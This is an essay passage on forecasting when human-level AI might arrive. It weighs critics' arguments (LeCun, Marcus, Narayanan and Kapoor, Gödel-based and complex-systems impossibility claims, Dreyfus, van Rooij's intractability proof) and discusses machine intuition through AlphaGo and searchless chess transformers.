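Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks language models lack something more basic than memory. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his argument, a system that learns by predicting text has no model of how the world works, no connection to the senses and no ability to plan. LeCun proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which learns by observing the world and predicts what will happen in abstract terms, without filling in every detail. If a glass slides off a table, for example, it is useful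 to predict that the glass will break, but the path of each splinter hardly matters.

The planning part of his argument has looked weaker since September. In the ARC games, Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built a program to get through a maze, added rules for guards, modelled their patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. This behaviour is hard to explain unless the system had a model of the game and a plan. But the game was played on a two-dimensional grid that did not change while Astra decided what to do.

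Physical work is harder. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do them without noticing how difficult they are, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. A shortage of training data adds to the difficulty, because developers have an enormous amount of text to use but far less data about the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt.

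The paradox still describes AI fairly well, as LeCun's comparison of robots with an untrained eight-year-old suggests. Driverless taxis are a partial exception.

A lack of good robots would delay the thresholds that include physical work, but few people expect that delay to last a century. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought good, cheap robots were more likely than not to exist by 2043 if affordable AGI software came first.

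### Reliability on real work

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Sarma and colleagues place him among the critics who doubt both today's designs and how far deep learning can go at all. Such critics call deep learning systems brittle because they can do well on familiar cases and fail on slightly unusual ones.

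Progress on most benchmarks since 2022 shows no sign of having stalled. Marcus has a stronger case on reliability. In tests he designed with Hendrycks and other colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for avoiding invented facts. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work than those without it on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on a task outside them. An unreliable assistant is therefore more dangerous than a weak one, because its users can't easily tell which tasks to do themselves.

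LeCun has also made a mathematical argument about reliability. If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing *n* steps is

pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake, and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Long jobs would stay out of reach even for a very good model. The weak point of this argument is the assumption that a mistake can't be fixed. A model that noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its errors would in effect get 99.9% of steps right, which would raise its chance of completing 1,000 steps to 37%.

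*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on realistic examples of more than 6,000 ordinary office tasks, drawn from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs. Workers with experience of the job marked each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept it without changes.

On average, 60% of answers reached that level, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success varied by field, from 50% for legal work to 69% for written tasks in installation and repair.

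Task length mattered much less than LeCun's formula implies. Near the average success rate, success was only 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On a METR curve where the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the same tenfold increase would cut success from 60% to 13%. The two kinds of work may differ in how many steps depend on one another, since one bug can stop a whole program from running, while a memo with a weak paragraph can still be useful.

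The best models' success rate on tasks that take about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years and that by 2030 models will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks. They treat this as a fast scenario because growth in compute may slow.

Even with a 95% success rate, a worker who did 20 tasks a day would hand in one unacceptable piece of work a day on average. Cutting a 30% failure rate to 1% takes almost five halvings, which at the estimated pace would take until 2036 to 2039. Cutting it to 0.1% would take until about 2043 to 2048. Eighteen months of data is a thin basis for such a long extrapolation, and the last few errors may be much harder to remove than the first. But unreliability alone would delay this kind of work beyond 2066 only if improvement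 were much slower than it has been.

The study's choice of tasks favours AI. It includes only tasks that have a written component and on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Each task was also self-contained, with its background supplied, so the results show little about whether a model could do a job in which it had to find out what needed doing.

### The case for slow adoption

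Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. As Sarma and colleagues set out the argument, a hospital or bank that wants to use AI needs regulators' approval, has to settle who is liable for mistakes and must reorganise its staff. Each step takes time however good the software is, and workers or voters may resist. Productivity can fall at first, because companies pay for training and new procedures before they benefit from them.

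Some evidence supports this view. A study of Denmark found that AI had almost no effect on the wider economy up to early 2024. In METR's trial, programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster, so a company that relies on its staff's impressions may overestimate its gains.

However, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, far faster than electricity spread. A sufficiently capable system might also remove obstacles to its own adoption by learning how an office works and redesigning its procedures. Current adoption figures can't show whether it would, because no such system has been for sale. The early Danish data are also old by this field's standards.

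Narayanan and Kapoor's case is mainly about what happens after a capability exists, so someone can accept all of it and still expect AGI soon. But slow adoption could also delay the capability itself, because AI companies need revenue to pay for larger training runs. And if models have to learn jobs partly by doing them, they can't learn the jobs that nobody gives them. Both effects seem more likely to delay AGI by years than by a century.

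### From one method to every method

Most of these critics say AGI needs something new, and some expect it to be found fairly soon. LeCun wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but that it could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that deep learning needs specific new ideas with AGI arriving between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. They associate the view that deep learning has reached fundamental limits with the 2050s or later, which could be before or after 2066.

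Chollet doesn't regard human-level AI as impossible either. He thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For instance, people are very good at finding the shortest route between a small number of points, but they do worse than a crude rule of thumb at finding the longest. A machine would therefore not need unlimited reasoning power to match us. He wrote in 2019 that researchers might gradually build systems that cover the same range of problems as people, and that he saw no reason in principle why human efficiency should be the upper limit.

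Correctly predicting that a method will fall short may not help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. From 2019 to 2024, the main way to improve language models was to train larger ones on more text. Critics said this would not enable models to solve unfamiliar problems, and results on ARC-AGI, where plain language models still do badly, suggest they were right. But developers then trained models to reason before answering, and the weakness shrank within about two years. This change also makes the 2025 survey hard to interpret, because a respondent who thought "current approaches" would fail may have meant only larger models or may have included the new reasoning methods.

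The next gap could take much longer to close. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality public text may run out between 2026 and 2032, and researchers disagree about how far AI-generated text can replace it. Some critics also suspect that present systems can't make the conceptual leap to a better design. If so, people would have to invent it, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would stall when it was needed.

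How much this matters for 2066 and 2126 depends on how many new ideas are missing. Suppose that researchers have a 2% chance each year of finding the next one, and that they must find them one at a time:

| Ideas still missing | Chance of finding them all in 40 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55% | 87% |
| Two | 19% | 60% |
| Three | 5% | 32% |

The 2% figure is invented and probably low for a field with so many researchers and so much money. A forecaster who expects a single missing idea to take about ten years in effect gives it a 7% chance of being found each year, which leaves a 6% chance that it is still missing after 40 years. A critic who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2126 has to believe either that several hard ideas are missing and research will find them slowly, or that no idea would be enough.

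## Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Some philosophers and scientists argue that no computer can ever have general intelligence. Few AI researchers agree (3.9% of those in the October 2026 Cybernews poll said nobody can build AGI), but the question matters a great deal for forecasts to 2126, because most other obstacles only cause delay. A forecaster might think AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2126 if it is possible. If she also sees a 10% chance that it is impossible, her overall probability is 81%. To get below 20%, she would have to be at least 78% sure that AGI is impossible.

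### The argument from the brain

The main argument that human-level AI is possible starts from the fact that general intelligence already exists:

1. The human brain produces general intelligence.
2. The brain is a physical system and does this through physical processes.
3. A machine could reproduce the processes that matter.
4. Therefore a machine could have general intelligence.

Almost nobody in this debate denies that the brain is physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is impossible, call themselves strict materialists. The dispute is over whether a machine could reproduce the brain processes that intelligence depends on, and nobody knows exactly which processes those are.

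Whole-brain emulation would require no theory of intelligence. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, map its neurons and their connections, write a program that simulates how each neuron responds to the others, and connect the program to a real or simulated body. If the copy were accurate enough, it would do what the person does, even if nobody understood why.

Emulating a human brain would be an enormous task. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, puts the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, so a human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also falls far short of an emulation, because it doesn't show how each connection changes as the animal learns.

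The argument from the brain doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. Physics also allows travel to another star, but that doesn't make the trip likely by 2126. Forecasters can use estimates of the brain's computing speed to predict a date, but those estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000. The argument also doesn't show that language models, or even digital computers, can reach human-level intelligence. It is a good reason not to put the chance of AGI near zero, but it provides little basis for a more specific estimate.

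### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, called axioms, with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if those rules never lead to a contradiction. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, in any such system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove that sentence, it could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which means the sentence is true.

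Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this result to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. If the system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the machine can't prove.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The mathematician Roger Penrose developed the Lucas-Penrose argument, which is based on Gödel’s theorem, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding doesn't follow an algorithm, so the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument would, if successful, refute the view that a machine could have the same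 cognitive abilities as people, but critics have raised numerous objections.

The standard objection to Lucas's argument is that people can't always see that a system's Gödel sentence is true. Gödel proved only that it is true *if* the system is consistent. A mathematician has good reason to believe that simple arithmetic is consistent. But Lucas's argument requires her to know the same about a program that matches all of her own mathematical abilities, which would be far too complicated for her to check. The program can also prove that its Gödel sentence is true if the program is consistent, so she and the program are in the same position.

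People may not be consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were plainly true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him they led to a contradiction. If human reasoning contains contradictions, a program that matched it would contain them too, and Gödel's theorem limits only what consistent systems can prove. A defender of Lucas could answer that people give up a contradiction once they notice it, but programmers can write software that does the same.

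The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in an article also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962). His best-known point is that Lucas, like a machine, cannot consistently assert certain truths. One example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and we wouldn't conclude from this that he is less intelligent than his readers. Coder, in *Goedel's Theorem and Mechanism*, objected that the theorem could prove at most that *some* minds are not machines. Most people have never followed Gödel's proof, yet they have general intelligence.

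Even if the argument from Gödel's theorem were sound, it would have little effect on a forecast, because no occupation requires anyone to recognise the Gödel sentence of their own mind. Gödel's limit applies to every program, including the one that helped to prove the four colour theorem.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith first made their case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and defended it again in October 2026. It runs as follows:

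1. Computers run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In this argument, a complex system has parts that depend on one another, constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, and changes in ways that no fixed set of equations captures. Most importantly, it is non-ergodic, which means that the average from following one case for a long time can differ greatly from the average across many cases at once.

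Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average across many players rises by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have an average of about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average, so it is almost useless for predicting what will happen to any one player.

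They think machine learning has a similar problem. Training reduces a model's average error on *n* examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where *f(xᵢ)* is the model's answer to example *i*, *yᵢ* is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average is a reliable guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Conversation, work and politics keep producing situations unlike earlier ones, so good results in training guarantee nothing.

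That is true, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the model will fail. People also learn from the past and face new situations without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But since they believe the brain is physical, some physical mechanism must provide the ability. They need a reason why no computer could do the same job, and their reason is that nobody could obtain the model.

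The argument therefore depends on whether a machine has to model a brain to match its performance. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, though its programmers had no model of his brain. Chess is a closed world with fixed rules, so that example proves little about open-ended work, but language models also learned to do physics without anyone writing equations for how a physicist thinks. Evolution also produced the brain without using a mathematical model.

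Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, and they count language models among them. The remaining question is how good a partial model has to be. Meteorologists can't fully model the atmosphere, which is also a complex system, but their forecasts for the next few days are good enough for airlines to plan flights. Human-level AI needs to be about as good as people, who also make many mistakes, and the mathematics of non-ergodic systems doesn't rule that out.

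Landgrebe and Smith also reject brain emulation. Some physicists accept the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is an unproven conjecture, and that using it would require knowing the exact state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They are right that nobody could measure this. But a person stays intelligent through a night's sleep, a cup of coffee and the loss of some brain cells, so intelligence can't depend on the exact state of every particle. They point out that drugs and mental illness can do great harm by disturbing only part of the system, but this shows that some details matter a lot, not that all of them do.

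Their last objection to emulation is that even a perfect copy would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and couldn't predict an open environment. But a copy of an engineer, for example, wouldn't need to predict its environment. It would only have to respond to a new kind of bridge as well as the engineer would.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticize a popular argument for AGI. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and enthusiasts infer that some network could therefore behave like a person. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't show that training on limited data would ever find that network. The inference also assumes that a person's behaviour is a fixed function of their situation. The theorem removes one possible obstacle to AGI, but it is poor evidence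 that anyone will build it.

Their view also leads them to predict that machines will fail on tests that designers constantly renew and keep out of the training data. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark that includes unpublished code, on which leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025. Comparable models scored over 70% on the older SWE-bench Verified, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also harder. More recent results count against the prediction. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC games that its developers had never seen, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't have been copied from training data, because no earlier proof existed. These results show that a model can succeed on problems whose answers were not in its training data, though not that AI can handle every kind of novelty.

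Smith has made even stronger claims. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports the view of Smith and his co-author that no engineer could build a machine to rival a crow. Smith also said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That claim is weaker than impossibility, since mathematics can change a great deal in a century. In their 2026 paper, the two respond to this gap by adding that they don't think the human mind can create such mathematics, but they offer no proof.

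### Computers that are not in the world

Ragnar Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher of science, revives an argument by Hubert Dreyfus. He claims that human-like intelligence requires an understanding of causes and a lot of tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. People get both, he says, by having a body, growing up in a culture and acting on things. Computers do none of this, so he concludes that they will never have human-like intelligence.

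Fjelland's argument about causes rests on the difference between observing and intervening. The price of petrol has risen along with his age, but neither causes the other. In London around 1850, the physician John Snow noticed a correlation between cholera deaths and water supply. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 households supplied by one water company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by another. When Snow closed a pump he suspected and the epidemic ended, he had better evidence of a cause. Fjelland argues that a computer that only finds patterns in data can never get from correlation to cause.

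He borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak to show how much understanding depends on context. A skilled psychiatrist works hard to treat patients who have nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a terror of being watched, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and that the patients are prisoners. Studying their brain chemistry would not have explained their condition, but anyone who knows where they are understands it at once.

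The story shows that an intelligent system needs to know about the human world, but not that it must have lived in it. Most people who understand the story have never been in a camp. They learned about the camps from books, films and other people. People also learn about causes secondhand. Hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes cancer has tested it, and as Fjelland himself explains, the researchers who established it had to rely on correlations because a proper trial would have taken decades.

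Computers can also intervene. Astra ran a simple experiment in the ARC games, where it had to press keys to find out what they did. Driverless taxis act on a physical street, and a robot could in principle spend years among people. Fjelland's premise that computers are not in the world describes how people used them in 2020, which engineers can change.

His evidence is also dated. He questioned Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won an annual prize for the most human-like program five times. It correctly answered whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands, and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why. Current language models can explain this easily. Even so, he may be right that some of what people learn through their bodies never gets into text. That would matter most for nursing, childcare and the skilled trades, so it would affect HLMI and FAOL more than LEAP's AGI.

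### A proof that learning is intractable

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that thinking is a kind of computation, but argue that finding the right program is so hard that nobody will ever manage it in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that the task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires grow explosively as situations become more complex. For example, if the number of steps doubled with each extra bit of information, a 10-bit situation would take about 1,000 steps. A 100-bit situation would take about 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second.

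They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect unlimited examples of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a program that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), and her method may fail on most attempts. The margin may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of *n*.

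The proof links her task to a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The problem is to decide, given a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers, whether a short program predicts every answer perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could run it on the stream several times and test the resulting programs on new questions. If a perfect program exists, her method should find one that beats the coin. If none of her programs beats it, no perfect program exists. She could therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, which is a contradiction, so her fast learning method can't exist.

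Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call present systems "decoys". If their proof applied to real AI development, it would be a strong reason to doubt AGI even by 2126, because faster computers help very little when the computation required grows explosively.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in a proposed proof that machine learning cannot produce human-level AI. The proof assumes that the learning method must work on *every* stream of examples that a fast program could generate, but human-level AI only requires a method that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regular patterns of edges and shapes.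 The proof shows that some streams are impossible to learn quickly, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

Guerzhoy shows how serious this problem is by applying the proof to other tasks. If the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, take the place of human behaviour, the same steps "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The steps would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

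One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results cannot be learned from examples, such as secret codes. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps and the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but we would learn nothing interesting about intelligence from that failure.

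Guerzhoy also points out that every learning method has built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The 2012 network succeeded on photographs partly because its design suited images. A valid proof would have to give a precise mathematical definition of "human-like" and then show that no design suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI impossible.

His objection succeeds, and the performance of language models strengthens it. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better than chance, and language models predict human writing far better than that. The theorem is about what happens as situations get longer, so success at any one length doesn't refute it, but that success suggests that much of human behaviour is among the learnable cases. The proof also concerns machines that behave like people, but reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to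 imitate anyone, and the forecasts in the surveys and on LEAP concern how well a machine does the work.

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest again present the intractability result as established and don't respond to Guerzhoy's objection.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he looks up the symbols in the book and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. A common reply is that the whole room understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

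Searle used the Chinese room, which people often cite as an argument against AGI, to attack the claim that a suitably programmed computer "is a mind" (as quoted by Fjelland). He assumed that the room gives excellent answers, so the thought experiment can't show that a machine would fail to give them. Whether such a machine understands anything may matter a great deal for how we should treat it, but all five thresholds in the forecasts concern what a machine can do. If the rule book also covered law, medicine and programming, and the man following it worked quickly and cheaply enough, the room could meet LEAP's definition of AGI even though he still knew no Chinese.

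## Whether machines can learn intuition

The rule book in Searle's room works only if somebody has written down every rule that a fluent speaker follows. But people know a great deal that nobody has turned into rules, and some critics of AI conclude that machines can't acquire this knowledge. It often appears as intuition, a fast judgement that people can't give their reasons for.

Intuition covers several abilities, and machines are much better at some than at others. Expert intuition is trained pattern recognition, as when a chess master glances at a board and sees a strong move. Everyday intuition concerns objects and people. Almost everyone expects a dropped cup to fall, and can hear in a friend's voice that something is wrong. Creative insight produces an idea that others couldn't find themselves but recognise as right once they see it.

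### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic statement of the problem in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*. Monoskop's *Michael Polanyi* quotes its starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. For example, we can pick a familiar face out of a million, but we usually can't say how. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he explains that when we recognise a whole, we attend to it and are aware of its parts only as clues to it. The parts look different when we attend to them one at a time. So a woman who tries to list the features of her brother's face is doing something different from when she spots him in a crowd.

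In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book, the philosopher Dreyfus (1992) describes his work since 1965 as a series of attempts to justify one hunch, that programs made of facts and rules would never have common sense. In his 1965 critique, he argued that people notice things at the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the accidental and tolerate ambiguity, and that programs could do none of this. As evidence, he pointed out that no program had become chess champion, proved an interesting theorem or translated languages well.

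Computers have since done all three. Deep Blue won at chess with hand-written rules and a huge amount of search, so Dreyfus underestimated how far rules could go in a closed game. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had objected early on in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm might do something, he took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could.

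Dreyfus's argument about relevance was stronger. In one of his examples, a baseball manager has a computer full of player statistics. Late in a game he replaces a batter, and the substitute hits a home run, but the team's owner complains that the computer showed a lower average for the substitute. The manager answers that the substitute does better in day games, like this one. The owner replies that he does worse against left-handed pitchers, like the one he faced. More statistics would only prolong the argument, because the manager's skill lies in seeing which facts matter that day. A rule for choosing the relevant facts would need another rule to determine when it applied.

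In 1986 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, added an account of how people become skilled. A beginner at chess follows rules about things anyone can identify, such as the value of each piece. With experience she starts to see weaknesses and threats, then to choose goals, and eventually she sees at once what to do. The brothers denied that an expert still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously. Dreyfus compared that idea to claiming that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

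This hurt programs built from written facts and rules far more than other kinds of AI, and for its first few decades the field mostly tried to build such programs. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to record the millions of things everybody takes for granted. Lenat knew how hard this would be. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", a reader knows that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" would be the window. Dreyfus argued that we understand this by imagining what we would want and do in Mary's place, and that no list of facts about dogs and windows could replace that. He also noticed that a database takes longer to search as it grows, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find the relevant fact faster.

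### What Dreyfus expected of neural networks

Polanyi's observation doesn't apply directly to neural networks, because they don't need anyone to state the rules. In a 1988 essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted the two schools of AI, one that modeled intelligence on problem solving and used logic, and another that started from learning and used statistics. By 1992 Dreyfus was pleased to see researchers moving to the second school, but he thought it was probably only getting "its deserved chance to fail".

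His main reason was that a network must generalise from its examples as people would, and nothing ensures that it will. He told a story, without giving a source, about an army project to detect tanks among trees. The network did very well, but then someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. The story may be a legend, but networks do take shortcuts like this.

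Dreyfus also argued that when people choose the examples and supply the answers, the intelligence is theirs. Reinforcement learning avoids this objection because the system learns from the results of its own actions. He described a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, with no expert to tell it which moves were right. But he thought a learning system would also have to judge the value of situations it had never encountered, even when these vastly outnumbered the ones in its training, and to approach each situation from a perspective and look for what mattered in it. He considered substantial progress toward these two abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future.

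Dreyfus did not say that AI was impossible. He wrote that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible, and that engineers might in principle copy the brain's mechanisms for use in restricted fields. Ragnar Fjelland goes further than Dreyfus in saying that artificial general intelligence will "never" be achieved. For a forecast to 2126, an obstacle that nobody in 1992 could see how to overcome is much less serious than a permanent one.

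### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, whose predictions about chess and theorems came true decades later than he expected, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue brings up something stored in an expert's memory, and that memory supplies the answer. He and a colleague had estimated that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to acquire.

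In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein adopted Simon's definition of intuition, though they had expected to disagree about almost everything. Klein, who had spent his career admiring experts, had found that fire commanders usually think of only one plan, imagine carrying it out, and adjust it if it wouldn't work. Kahneman had long documented bad judgement, beginning with his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell how each candidate for officer training would do, but his assessments turned out to be almost worthless.

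Kahneman and Klein concluded that people develop trustworthy intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must get enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fires and sick babies meet the first condition because there are usually signs before a building collapses or an infection becomes obvious. Share prices don't, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict them. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein mention a physician of the early 20th century who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

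Their account also makes tacit knowledge look less mysterious. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases in detail and found a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses. So even when an expert can't state her reasons, others may be able to find them, though it may take a lot of work.

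The two accounts lead to different expectations of machine learning. The table's middle column gives the strongest version of the view that skill needs a body and a culture. That version is stricter than anything Dreyfus claimed in 1992.

| Ability | If skill needs a body and a culture | If intuition is recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | Possible, because fixed rules shut out the rest of life | Machines match experts after enough games |
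| Sense of objects | Out of reach for a system that never handles anything | Enough video should teach it |
| Sense of people | Out of reach without feelings and an upbringing | Learnable wherever there are records of how things turned out |
| New ideas | Rare, because they take a feel for what matters | Learnable wherever something can check the idea |
| Politics decades ahead | No clear prediction | Nobody becomes skilled, human or machine |

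The last row gives anyone who feels sure about when AGI will arrive a reason for doubt. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted long-range events no better than untrained newspaper readers, which they attribute to the events being too complex to predict. AGI has never arrived before, so nobody has had practice at sensing its approach. A researcher's strong feeling that AGI is close, or that the idea is absurd, is therefore poor evidence about whether it will exist by 2066, even if she has good intuition about which experiment to run next.

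### Go and chess

Go was the obvious game for testing machine intuition. A player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves, too many to look far ahead without some sense of which ones deserve attention. Strong players often call a position good or bad without being able to say why, and programmers never managed to write this intuition down as rules.

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned intuition. Its policy network assigned a probability to each legal move in a given board position. The developers first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. It then improved by playing against versions of itself. During a game, the network proposed a handful of moves and a search procedure worked out where they might lead. Klein's fire commanders similarly think of a plan and then imagine how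 it would play out.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game it placed a stone where almost no professional would have, and several commentators took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo's policy network estimated the chance that a human would play there at about 1 in 10,000. Experts later admired the move. It fits Kahneman and Klein's description of creative intuition quite well, in which weaker players can often see the point of a star's idea once someone explains it. Lee won the fourth game with an equally improbable move of his own, after which AlphaGo played badly for some time.

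AlphaGo seems to have made one of the two advances that Dreyfus thought were out of reach. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so nearly every position in a real game was new to the program. But Dreyfus was right that the skill would have to come from experience, since nobody at DeepMind could have specified what good shape looks like.

AlphaGo also used search, so its result doesn't show how much intuition can do alone. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a chess program that doesn't search during play. Its developers took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The program plays the move this network rates highest. It played at grandmaster level against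 people and solved difficult puzzles, including positions not in its training data, so it can't have been recalling stored answers.

The objection is that the intuition was second-hand, because Stockfish reached its judgements by search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network, which is accurate, and the developers say much the same. Self-play removes the need for such a teacher, but not for search. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from millions of games against itself and used a tree search to choose its moves.

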